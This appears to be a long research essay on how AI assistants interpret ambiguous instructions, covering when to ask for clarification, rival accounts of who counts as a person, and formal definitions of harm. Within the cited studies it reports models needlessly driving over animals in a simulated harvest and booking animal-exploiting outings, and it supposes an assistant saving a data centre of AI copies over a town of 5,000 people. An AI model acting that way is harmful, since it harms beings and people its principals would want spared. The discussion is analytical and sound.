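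After this training, a small model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous financial queries and 26% of clear ones. About 16% of the queries in that collection were ambiguous, so out of 100 queries the model would ask for clarification on about 14 that needed it and 22 that didn't.

An assistant can also answer every reading of a request instead of asking which one the user meant. Xu and colleagues built a system that checks whether a request is ambiguous and, if so, answers up to four readings separately. In tests with simulated users, it needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than a system that asked. This approach would work for the county with the reservoir, which could use two totals, but less well for the clinic, because its instruction had 36 readings and an assistant can't both delete a record and keep it.

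### From "which year?" to "what is harm?"

Most of these tests concern factual or practical ambiguity, such as which film, which year or how to take an average. They give good evidence that assistants often decide silently when a short question would have revealed what the user wanted. They don't measure how often an assistant asks what its principal means by "harm" or "person". The social situations come closest, but they too concern a matter of fact, since the supervisor presumably knows why she was cold. With contested concepts, assistants might ask more often than in these tests, because developers train models to be careful about controversial subjects, or less often, because people use these words every day without defining them.

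The remedies may also work poorly for contested concepts. Training with CIGAsk requires a correct answer, and nobody can look up whether a frightening book harms a child. A developer could treat whatever each user wants as correct, but that only works if users know what they want. The simulated user in Dutta and colleagues' experiment always had definite preferences, and when the model asked about anything outside them, it replied, "Please proceed with your best judgment." A busy official might say the same about the unborn. The assistant would then use its default, but the official would at least know there had been a choice.

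### A rule for when to ask

A simple rule is to ask when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the cost of the question:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the assistant's reading is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the loss from asking. If p is 20%, L is 50 and c is 2, guessing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the assistant should ask. With the same L and c, it should ask whenever the chance of a wrong reading is above 4%. This assumes that the reply removes the risk. If half of all principals reply "use your judgment", a question in the 20% case prevents an average loss of only 5, which is still more than the 2 lost by asking.

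The idea comes from the study of the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work from the 1950s and 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version for AI agents. For each question it might ask, the agent considers the possible replies and estimates how well its best action would turn out after each. It averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each reply is, then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest score if that score is above zero. In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

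All three quantities are hard to estimate. Wu and Xiao's results suggest that a model's confidence is a poor guide to p. The burden of asking depends on what else the principal is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows this for one person who supervises several agents. A question from one agent delays the answers to the others, so no policy that treats each agent separately is always optimal. The paper also shows that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because the person can reply while it does that work.

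### Whose losses?

The loss is hard to estimate for a different reason, which is that it depends on whose losses the assistant counts. Suppose the county's assistant is unsure whether "people affected" includes expected births, and puts the chance of a wrong reading at 20%. If the total is wrong, the official has to run the count again, a loss of 5. The expected loss is then 1, which is less than the trouble of asking, so the assistant should guess. But suppose the children born beside the reservoir would also lose 45 in missed compensation. If the assistant counts that too, the total loss is 50 and the expected loss is 10, so it should ask.

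To choose between 5 and 50, the assistant has to decide whether the losses of people not yet born count. That is nearly the same question it was considering asking the official. If it already assumes those losses don't count, then under the rule it won't ask.

Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring only how well an action suits the user and how much effort the user has to make. They also set the stakes themselves, making a correct guess at an animal worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis worth 10. Both choices are reasonable for an experiment, but an office assistant that counts only the user's losses is taking a position on whose losses matter.

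Estimating the chance of a wrong reading raises a similar difficulty. If "wrong" means a reading the official would reject, the assistant has nothing to estimate when the official has no view. If it means a mistaken view of who counts, the assistant has to judge the dispute.

Asking which meaning is intended can also introduce a hidden preference. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it doesn't, whereas a single answer to a question like "Should a company prioritize profit or employee well-being?" imports values that weren't in the question. But an assistant that asks about expected births and not about tourists has already decided which omission is worth the official's time, and the options it offers leave others out. Still, the official can see the question and object to it, which they couldn't do if they were given only a total.

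### One question for thousands of decisions

An assistant has more reason to ask what a term means when one reading will decide many cases. Suppose a hospital asks an assistant to flag every report that describes harm among 10,000 incident reports, and 300 of them describe patients who were frightened but not injured. Count each wrongly sorted report as a loss of 1 and asking a question as a loss of 2, and suppose the assistant's reading of "harm" has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the assistant considers each report separately, the expected loss from not asking is only 0.2, so it never asks. But the same reading decides all 300 reports, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 300 = 60, and a single question at the start could prevent it.

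The assistant should therefore apply the rule to the term rather than to each case. It should also ask which meaning is intended without waiting for the principal to raise the matter, because some principals never do. For example, the official screening grants for the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) never defined his key term.

Xu and colleagues found that after the user replied, adding their choice to the original request as one extra clause worked as well as starting with a specific request. When models rewrote the whole request instead, they usually kept the choice but lost something else, such as a formula, and the share of correct results was 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points lower.

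Even a clear definition may not be enough. In Wu and Xiao's invented vocabularies, supplying the definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 70% to 97%, but in real contracts definitions fixed only about half the errors. The hospital's answer about frightened patients won't determine whether a delayed diagnosis that made no difference was harmful. The assistant can ask again when it encounters such a report, unless the case is too complex to explain to a person.

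## Who counts as a person when an assistant is told to protect, count or notify people?

Few principals would think to define "people" in an instruction, and developers leave similar words undefined in their own rules. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" as one of its goals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to take account of the wellbeing of "third parties" when it conflicts with what operators or users want. A reader could take "others" to include a fetus, a pig or another AI system, or to exclude all of them. An assistant that doesn't ask who is meant has to use its default interpretation.

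### Five accounts of who counts

One account defines a person by species. John Noonan, an American legal scholar, argued in *An Almost Absolute Value in History* (1970) that anyone conceived by human parents is human, whatever they can do or feel, so a fetus has much the same right to life as an adult.

The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke based personhood on psychological capacities. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) quotes his definition of a person as "a thinking intelligent Being, that has reason and reflection" and can recognise itself as the same being at different times. Locke had read about a parrot that could hold a conversation. He thought people would call such an animal a rational parrot and not a man, but it would be a person by his definition.

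In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argued that beings deserve moral consideration if they are sentient, meaning they can have experiences that feel good or bad. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and Singer argued that equal suffering matters equally in any species. He called the opposing attitude speciesism and compared it to racism.

Other philosophers think moral standing depends on how beings live together. Mark Coeckelbergh argues in *Growing Moral Relations* (2012) that moral status grows through social practices, and *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) draws on his work. His view would explain why a family dog has a standing in many homes that a pig of similar intelligence lacks.

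Legislators can define who counts as a person. Under the Dictionary Act, which defines words used in US federal statutes, "person" includes companies unless the context indicates otherwise. In 2002 Congress added that "person" includes every human infant born alive, and left the legal status of the unborn unchanged.

Singer and Coeckelbergh mainly asked whose interests count, and a being's interests can count even if it isn't a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, explain that a person has a stronger kind of standing, because persons can make claims on each other as equals. A farmer and a vegetarian may therefore agree that a pig isn't a person but disagree about how much its suffering matters. The law, by contrast, treats companies as persons, but hardly anyone who objects to closing a company does so because they think the company itself would suffer.

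### One instruction and six doubtful cases

The table applies these accounts to the instruction "minimise the number of people harmed". Under the sentience and social relations accounts, "yes" means the being's interests count, which may not be what the principal meant by "people".

| Being | Species | Psychological capacities | Sentience | Social relations | US law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetus at ten weeks | Yes | No | Very probably not | Often | Varies by state and purpose |
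| Patient in a permanent coma | Yes | No, if the capacities are gone | No, if the patient feels nothing | Usually | Yes |
| Dead patient | Usually not | No | No | Often | Mostly not |
| Company | No | Disputed | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Pig | No | Probably not | Yes | Seldom, unless it is a pet | No |
| AI system | No | Disputed | Unknown | For some users | No |

Ordinary people's views don't match any one column. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews surveys in which people rated minds for agency, the capacity to plan and act, and for experience, the capacity to sense and feel. In one survey, people rated every AI system listed as having more agency than a human fetus but less experience. In another, they rated a social robot's capacity for experience about as low as a dead person's.

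The choice of account can change what an assistant does. In an invented case, gas is leaking in a hospital where an assistant controls the vents. If it opens the east vent, the gas will injure two nurses. If it opens the west vent, the gas will injure a woman who is ten weeks pregnant, her fetus, and a patient in a permanent coma. If the assistant counts every living human being as a person, it counts three people to the west and opens the east vent. If it counts only beings with Locke's capacities, it counts one person to the west and opens the west vent. If it counts legal persons, in a state where a fetus isn't one, it counts two on each side and has to choose in some other way.

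The hospital would surely insist that the patient in the coma counts, and a good assistant should know that. But the assistant must still decide whether to count the fetus, which makes the difference between a tie and a count of three to two.

Some instructions avoid part of the problem. An assistant told to notify everyone whose medical records have leaked doesn't have to decide whether a fetus is a person, because a fetus can't receive a letter. It still has to decide what to do about patients who have died. American health privacy rules require hospitals to write to the next of kin if they have an address. In a business with no such rule, the assistant would have to decide for itself whether "everyone" includes the dead.

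### How models treat animals

Researchers have tested models on animals much more than on the other doubtful cases. English speakers seldom call a pig a person, so these tests are mostly evidence about whose interests count. They are more relevant to an instruction to avoid harm than to one to protect people.

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements such as "Pheasant hunting is my favorite sport." The models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. The share classed as wrong was 28% for statements about meat, 30% for leather, 38% for hunting and 49% for fur. Sentience can't easily explain these differences, because a rabbit can suffer whether it is raised for meat or fur. Western custom fits them better, since many countries restrict fur farming and people everywhere eat meat. Part of the gap may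 also come from the species in the statements, because the models classed 69% of the statements about rabbits as wrong but only 27% of those about sheep.

Other tests in the same study point to different accounts. When seven models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always saved one human rather than several animals, even 100 dogs or pigs. American adults showed a weaker preference for humans. But when a human and a chimpanzee with equal cognitive capacities needed the same medicine, all seven models were neutral. Five preferred the chimpanzee if its capacities were greater. People favoured the human in every case.

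Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest that the models' answers may depend on cognitive capacity, with dogs and pigs treated as having less of it. That would reconcile the two results, though the medicine dilemma also drew attention to capacity by mentioning it. It would not explain how four models responded when the researchers asked them to continue sentences about killing or eating animals. The models refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins but complied with 59% of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, which looks more like standing based on social relations.

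Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and they were answering questions. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, most of them newer, on booking outings for users who never mentioned animal welfare. For example, if a user wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, the model could book a bullfight or a flamenco show. Random choice would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 only 19%.

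Random choice is a poor baseline here because the researchers designed the harmful option to match each request most closely. A model that only tried to give users what they asked for would score below 65%. The effect of the system prompt is more informative. When it described a travel company that cares about people, animals and places, the models' average rate of avoiding exploitation rose by 48 percentage points. So the models could take animals into account, but often didn't when given an ordinary request.

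Training for helpfulness might contribute to this. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that a model scored lower on an English test of moral reasoning after training on helpful answers than after training on computer code. The test covers unfamiliar beings and AI welfare. The difference in scores disappeared when the test also used Malay and Hindi.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models drive tractors in a simulated harvest, with about 200 units of fuel each. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go round it, which usually took 2 units. One briefing said the game would score the models' morality but didn't define what was moral. With that briefing, five of the six models in the reasoning comparison had kill rates below 6%. Without it, all six had rates above 84%. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, which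 damaged the tractor, so the deaths weren't due to bad steering.

Most of these models seem to have counted animals when they interpreted "moral" and ignored them when they interpreted "bring in the harvest". They may have been more willing to drive over animals because it was a game. Even the moral reading was fragile, since adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from 3% to 18%. All nine models also killed wild animals more often than farm animals, whereas the models in the speciesism study were more protective of animals that people don't farm. The non-farmed animals in the two studies differ, since opossums and boars are not pets, but a model that protected the farmer's property would also kill farm animals less often.

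Safety training may affect which things a model treats as having minds. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, asked three small open models to rate how much of a mind various things have. The models gave animals an average of 4.04 out of 10, while 500 people gave them 6.25. The two sets of ratings were close for chatbots, other technology and natural things that aren't animals. When the researchers altered the models to weaken the effects of safety training, the rating for animals rose to 5.59. They concluded that training models not to claim consciousness also makes them attribute less mind to animals.

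The gap between these models and people is clear, though the models are old as well as small. The explanation is less certain, because the alteration also raised the rating for chatbots from 2.41 to 4.39, far above the 2.57 that people gave. It may have made the models give higher ratings in general. Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) describes a state law against chatbots leading minors to believe that the chatbots are alive or have human emotions. Developers may respond by training more models to deny having minds, which could add to the effect if Kim and colleagues are right.

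### The missing test on the fetus

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether models count a fetus when an instruction mentions people. The closest is *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which gave 43 models survey questions on divisive subjects, including one about the statement that a fetus is a person with rights. But its partisan score combines the answers on abortion with those on immigration and elections, so it can't show how the models responded to that statement.

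*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) scores replies about abortion from 0, for arguing that it should be illegal in all cases, to 10, for arguing that it should always be legal. Whether a fetus is a person is a separate question. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1971 that abortion can be permissible even if the fetus is a person, because nobody has a general duty to lend their body to keep someone else alive. A model could defend abortion on her grounds and still count the fetus among the people in the hospital with the gas leak.

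An example in *Don't Change My View* (2025) suggests that an operator's wording can affect whom a model counts as a person. Asked about abortion under a neutral prompt, a model listed when personhood begins as one of the main points of disagreement. When the prompt made it a member of a conservative Christian community, it wrote of supporting "mothers and unborn children". This is only one pair of answers, and both were about abortion, which most models would treat as controversial. A better test would give models two accident reports that differ only in whether a victim is pregnant, and compare the casualty counts.

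### The dispute over AI systems

Ward sets three conditions for an AI system to be a person. It must have agency, meaning that it adapts its behaviour in many environments to achieve coherent goals. It must have theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, and enough language to use that ability. It must also be self-aware, which includes being able to reflect on its own goals and change them. Ward found the evidence mixed in early 2025. Models beat humans on some tests of theory of mind, but he knew of no test of whether they could reflect on their goals. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, which is more relevant to agency than to self-reflection.

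Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use a test from the American political philosopher John Rawls. Under this test, a person can act on fair terms with others (a sense of justice) and pursue their own view of what is worthwhile (a conception of the good). They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could be a person. They don't think any current system qualifies, and they expect developers would have to build in these capacities deliberately. Part of the test's appeal is that people don't have to agree about consciousness before deciding whom to treat as an equal.

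Someone who cares about sentience will object that this misses what matters most, which is whether the system can suffer. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that we owe human beings far more than managing their pleasures and pains. This is a good argument that persons deserve more than comfort, but a less convincing one that a being with no feelings could be a person, because every person we know of has both the higher capacities and feelings.

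They see four possible responses to their argument: philosophers could add a requirement of sentience to Rawls's test, abandon the test, give artificial persons the same rights as humans, or recognise them as persons with different rights. They tentatively prefer the last, because an AI system would need different things to survive and have different reasons to cooperate. An assistant that adopted their view would have to include such a system when counting persons, but might not know what would harm it.

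Pasandi and Pasandi doubt that anyone can verify an AI system's inner states. They propose asking instead what obligations arise from people's relationships with the system, whether or not it is conscious. In one of their cases, some users' mental health got worse when the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, changed the chatbot's personality. But those users are people under all five accounts, so an assistant could count the harm to them without giving Replika any standing. A relational test also has the odd result that two identical programs could differ in standing because only one had devoted users.

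In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic writes that it wants neither to overstate the likelihood that Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests count, nor to dismiss it. By contrast, an Ohio bill described in Realnoe Vremya's *В Огайо предложили запретить признавать искусственный интеллект личностью* (2025) would define AI systems as nonsentient, deny them legal personhood and stop them from owning property. The bill could settle the legal status of AI systems, but defining them as nonsentient wouldn't determine whether they have feelings.

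### A test for what is surely not a person

It might seem safest for an assistant to count every being that it can't rule out as a person. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a test of this kind for a different purpose. He worried that an AI trying to predict human behaviour might simulate someone in so much detail that the simulation was a person, and then delete it. To prevent this, he wanted a test that returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else. A result of 0 would prove that something is not a person, while 1 would leave the question open. In *Nonperson predicate* (2015), he described these results as "Definitely not a person" and "Don't know".

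The test can be useful without a complete theory of personhood because it can leave some cases undecided. A test that always returned 1 would meet the definition, but it would never identify anything as a nonperson. Yudkowsky admitted he had no better one. A commenter thought few present-day cases were ambiguous, with exceptions including chimpanzees and Terri Schiavo, an American woman in a persistent vegetative state whose family fought in court over her feeding tube.

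Erring on the side of inclusion makes sense for Yudkowsky's purpose, because if the test wrongly returns 1, the AI only loses one way of making a prediction. An assistant's mistakes can cost other people more. Let q be the probability that a being is a person, E the loss from wrongly excluding it, and I the loss from wrongly including it. Including it has the lower expected loss if

q × E > (1 − q) × I

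which is the same as q > I / (E + I). If wrongly excluding a person is 99 times as bad as wrongly including something else, the assistant should include anything with more than a 1% chance of being a person. A rule that never risks excluding a person treats E as unlimited. In the hospital, an assistant with that rule would include the fetus and open the east vent, so the two nurses would bear the cost of its caution.

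The harm could be much greater with AI systems. Suppose a flood threatens both a town of 5,000 people and a data centre that runs a million copies of an AI system, with no backups. An assistant that counts everything it can't rule out as a person would save the data centre instead of the town. It might do so even if it weighted each copy by its chance of being a person, because a 1% chance for each of a million copies gives an expected total of 10,000 people. At 0.1%, the expected total would be 1,000, and it would save the town. The assistant would also have to decide whether a million copies are a million people.

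There is no agreed way to measure that chance. Better instruments might reveal more about what an AI system or a fetus can feel, but they wouldn't show whether feeling is what makes someone a person. Even the label "definitely not a person" is open to dispute. By Locke's definition, the test could safely return 0 for a fetus at ten weeks, but Noonan would consider that the very mistake the test was meant to prevent.

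## What counts as harm when an assistant is told to avoid it?

An assistant that has settled whose wellbeing counts still has to decide what it means to harm someone. The most widely accepted answer in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. A driver who breaks a cyclist's leg harms her because she would otherwise be uninjured.

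### A formula for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. They compare what someone did with a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment:

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have had. (The paper has an integral here, which also covers outcomes on a continuous scale.) The symbols mean:

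- h is the harm, a is the action someone took, x is the circumstances, and y is the outcome.
- ā is the default action, and Y_ā is the outcome it would have had.
- M is a causal model, which describes how actions and circumstances produce outcomes.
- P is the probability, given the model and what actually happened, that the default action would have led to y*.
- U is how well off the person is.
- max{0, …} turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula counts losses and ignores gains.

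To estimate the harm before acting, one averages h over the outcomes that the action might have.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so 80% survive again. U is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the default is no treatment. Treatment 1 causes no harm, since everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. With Treatment 2, half of the allergic patients would have recovered without treatment, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

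Out of 1,000 patients, Treatment 1 saves 300 who would have died. Treatment 2 saves 400 who would have died but kills 100 who would have lived. Both treatments save a net 300 lives, so an assistant told to maximise survival has no reason to prefer either, while an assistant told to avoid harm should choose Treatment 1.

The figure of 0.1 assumes that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered without the drug and patients who would have died. The harm would be zero if only the patients who would have died had the allergy, and 0.2 if only those who would have recovered had it. A trial can't show which is true, because nobody can both take a drug and go without it, so calculating the harm requires a causal model as well as data.

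### How averse to harm?

An assistant could apply the formula by maximising U − λh, where λ is the extra weight it gives to harm. Richens and colleagues give the example of Alice, who expects a return of $100 on her $80 investment, give or take about $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment as it is.

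An assistant that maximises Alice's expected return multiplies her investment by 20, so a loss of $100 would become a loss of $2,000. An assistant that dislikes variance never makes the clever trade, because the guaranteed $10 doesn't reduce the variance. If it dislikes variance enough, it cancels the investment, which costs Alice $20 on average. An assistant that maximises U − λh makes the trade if λ is about 12 or more, and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

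The instruction to "avoid harm" also doesn't specify λ, the weight given to harm. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, the best dose fell from 19.3 mg a day with λ at 0 to 17.3 mg with λ at 100. Lower doses could cut the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect.

They also proved that training on outcomes alone can't make an agent reliably averse to harm. For nearly any goal that depends only on actions and outcomes, some change in the environment would make the agent cause needless harm, even if its developer retrained it in the changed environment. Harm is needless here if another action would have caused less of it and served the person at least as well. The proof takes the default action as given.

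### Losses that would have happened anyway

The counterfactual account has trouble with backup causes. In a case philosophers discuss, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The account therefore implies that the heart attack didn't harm him, which is hard to believe.

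Richens and colleagues deal with such cases by counting only some of an action's effects. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. If we ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, Bob would still have his clubs had Alice not stolen them, so Alice harmed him.

It is hard to know which effects of an act to ignore when judging whether it harmed someone. Suppose Bob has $2, and Alice steals $1 before Eve can steal both. Most people would say that Alice harmed him. Suppose instead that Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Many people would say she didn't harm him, or at least not overall. The two cases have the same causal structure, because in both Alice does something bad that prevents something worse. Richens and colleagues ignore Eve's response in the theft but include it in the shooting.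 They accept that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer, because the question can be about the direct effect of her act or about all its effects.

This matters whenever a user could get the same help elsewhere. If someone misuses instructions that were easy to find online, the victim may be no worse off than if the assistant had refused to supply them. But a locksmith who opens a door for a burglar can't excuse himself by saying that another locksmith was available nearby.

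### Benefits withheld

Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs. If an act harms someone whenever they would have been better off without it, then Batman has harmed Robin. Most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him.

The formula gives the ordinary verdict, that keeping the clubs doesn't harm Robin, if the default action is to keep them. But if Robin were a customer who had already paid a clerk for them, the natural default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him. Customs also affect the default. A customer who leaves no tip arguably harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

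Assistants routinely leave out helpful information because they can't mention everything. Suppose a tenant asks a city's housing assistant how to appeal against a rent increase, and the assistant explains the appeal but doesn't mention a subsidy the tenant could claim. Whether it harmed the tenant depends on whether a housing office owes people that information, which an instruction to avoid harming tenants doesn't settle.

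### People who would not otherwise exist

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known objection to comparing how people fare with how they would otherwise have fared. It applies to the county planning a reservoir. Suppose the county can use a cheap lining, which will poison the water in sixty years, or a safe one, which takes two years longer to install. The delay would change when people move to the area, whom they meet and when they have children. The children living by the water in sixty years would therefore be different people depending on which lining the county chose.

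Some of these children fall ill from the water, but their lives are still worth living. They would never have been born if the county had chosen the safe lining, so its choice didn't make them worse off. On the counterfactual account, the county therefore hasn't harmed them. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He thought there could still be a moral objection to such choices, and that morality needs principles that don't depend on making particular people worse off.

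Another response, proposed by the American philosopher Elizabeth Harman, is that we harm people if we cause them pain, disease, disability or other bad states, whatever their alternative was. On her view, the county harms the children. Richens and colleagues object that this misses some harms. A thief who takes half of a lottery winner's prize has surely harmed her, but having half a jackpot is not a bad state.

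An assistant that compares long-term plans for the county will face this problem even if it is instructed to count future people. If it looks for people the cheap lining makes worse off, it may find very few and report that the plan is nearly harmless.

### A default level of wellbeing

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, proposed a rival definition. They replace the default action with a default level of wellbeing, d, which might be the level that the person could reasonably expect. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

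1. The person ends up below the default: U(o) < d, where o is the actual outcome.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused o rather than a better outcome.

They call the harm strict if it also meets a third condition, that the alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off.

Whether something counts as harm depends mostly on what "caused" means. To test whether an act caused an outcome, we imagine a different act, and we may hold other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and take away the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if the default is being alive.

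The two definitions give different answers in a case involving a self-driving car. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it in eight seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take control, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, his injuries would have been much worse. Let Bob's wellbeing be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the vehicle.

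Under the formula of Richens and colleagues, with doing nothing as the default, the harm is max{0, 0 − 0.5} = 0, so the car didn't harm Bob.

Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, if the default is being unhurt, Bob's outcome (0.5) is worse than the default (1). The car did not hit the stationary vehicle. If we hold that fixed and suppose that the car had not steered into the fence, Bob would have been unhurt. So steering into the fence caused his injury, and the car harmed him. The harm wasn't strict, because doing nothing would actually have been worse, and the manufacturer can argue that the car was right to cause it.

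An assistant told to list everyone the company's cars had harmed would include Bob on one definition and leave him out on the other. The verdict can also depend on which options someone thought to list. Bob says the manufacturer has described the case wrongly, because if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved round the vehicle without injury. If he is right and alerting him counts as an option, the harm is strict. The formula would now count him as harmed, since with alerting as the default the harm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

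Beckers and colleagues' definition also helps with the reservoir case. They adapted it from one that the philosopher Thomas Bontly proposed in a paper on the non-identity problem. If we hold the child's existence fixed and take away the poisoned water, the child is healthy, so the cheap lining harmed the child. But it is a little strange to hold the child's existence fixed while taking away the decision that led to the child's birth.

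Holding facts fixed can make an act count as harmful when it seems to have harmed no one. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had tried to rescue him, that sharpshooter would have held fire, but a second one would have shot the soldier instead, so the officer's decision made no difference. Yet if we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter didn't fire, the rescue succeeds, so on the rival definition the officer harmed the soldier.

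### The baseline decides the verdict

Both groups leave the choice of baseline to whoever applies their definition. Richens and colleagues compare this choice to a drug trial, where the researchers decide which treatment to give the control group. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for setting the default level and consider this flexibility an advantage. They point out that people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may simply have different defaults.

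The two treatments show how much depends on the choice of default. Richens and colleagues assume that natural recovery, resistance to Treatment 1 and the allergy to Treatment 2 are independent of each other. With that assumption, we can calculate the expected harm of each option against every default.

| What the doctor does | Default: no treatment | Default: Treatment 1 | Default: Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
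| Nothing | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Gives Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Gives Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

When harm is measured against a default option, the default itself always counts as harmless. The instruction "do no harm" is therefore consistent with different choices, depending on the default. If the default is no treatment, an assistant can leave the patient untreated, even though treatment would raise the chance of survival by 30 percentage points. If the default is Treatment 2, the assistant should give that drug, which kills a fifth of the people who take it.

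What someone owes the patient often suggests the default against which harm is judged. If the guidelines require Treatment 1, the default for a doctor is to give it, so a doctor who does nothing harms the patient. A passer-by who does nothing has only failed to help, because the natural default in that case is no treatment. An assistant that gives medical advice has to know whether its role is more like the doctor's or the passer-by's before it can tell whether doing nothing would harm the patient.

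Standard care can be a poor default. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the usual medicine for a mild illness, and it causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default is the usual medicine, the reaction doesn't count as harm under the formula. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and doesn't imply approval. Someone who wants to know whether the medicine harmed the patient should compare it with no treatment. This answers the objection only for someone who already knows which comparison they want.

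In another case from Beckers and colleagues, a hospital's AI system reads brain scans more accurately than people do, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with what would have happened if a person had read the scan. The hospital compares it with what could have happened under its policy of using the system, which is the best policy available. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) defines harm using the family's baseline. A system that supports an expert causes harm only in cases the expert would have got right alone, and its designer sets a limit on the average harm it may cause. A system could be better than the expert overall and still exceed that limit.

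A baseline can also shift over time. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invented an example with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active. They rank six outcomes from worst to best: death, tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics, tuberculosis that resists weak ones, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them. The options are:

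- No treatment: a sixth of patients die within a year, and the rest still have latent tuberculosis.
- Strong antibiotics: half get a cure with side effects, and half develop tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics.
- Weak antibiotics: a sixth get a cure without side effects, and the rest develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics.

A hospital might switch treatments whenever the change helps at least as many patients as it harms. At least half of its patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, so it adopts strong antibiotics. At least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so it switches again. But at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment, so two switches that each seemed to limit harm have left most patients worse off.

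This happens because the hospital compares each new drug with the latest standard of care. If it had kept no treatment as the baseline throughout, it would have stopped at strong antibiotics. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average wellbeing, which can't produce a cycle. If the six outcomes score from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5, so none is harmful compared with another. But averages can't distinguish Treatment 1 from Treatment 2, because both raise survival from 50% to 80%.

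Counting the patients harmed ignores how badly each one fares. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the harm rate, the proportion of people an action makes worse off, from the harm value, the expected size of the loss. Suppose one hospital schedule leaves ten patients in pain for a day each, and another leaves one patient in pain for a month. An assistant told to minimise harm would choose the second schedule if it went by the rate and the first if it went by the value.

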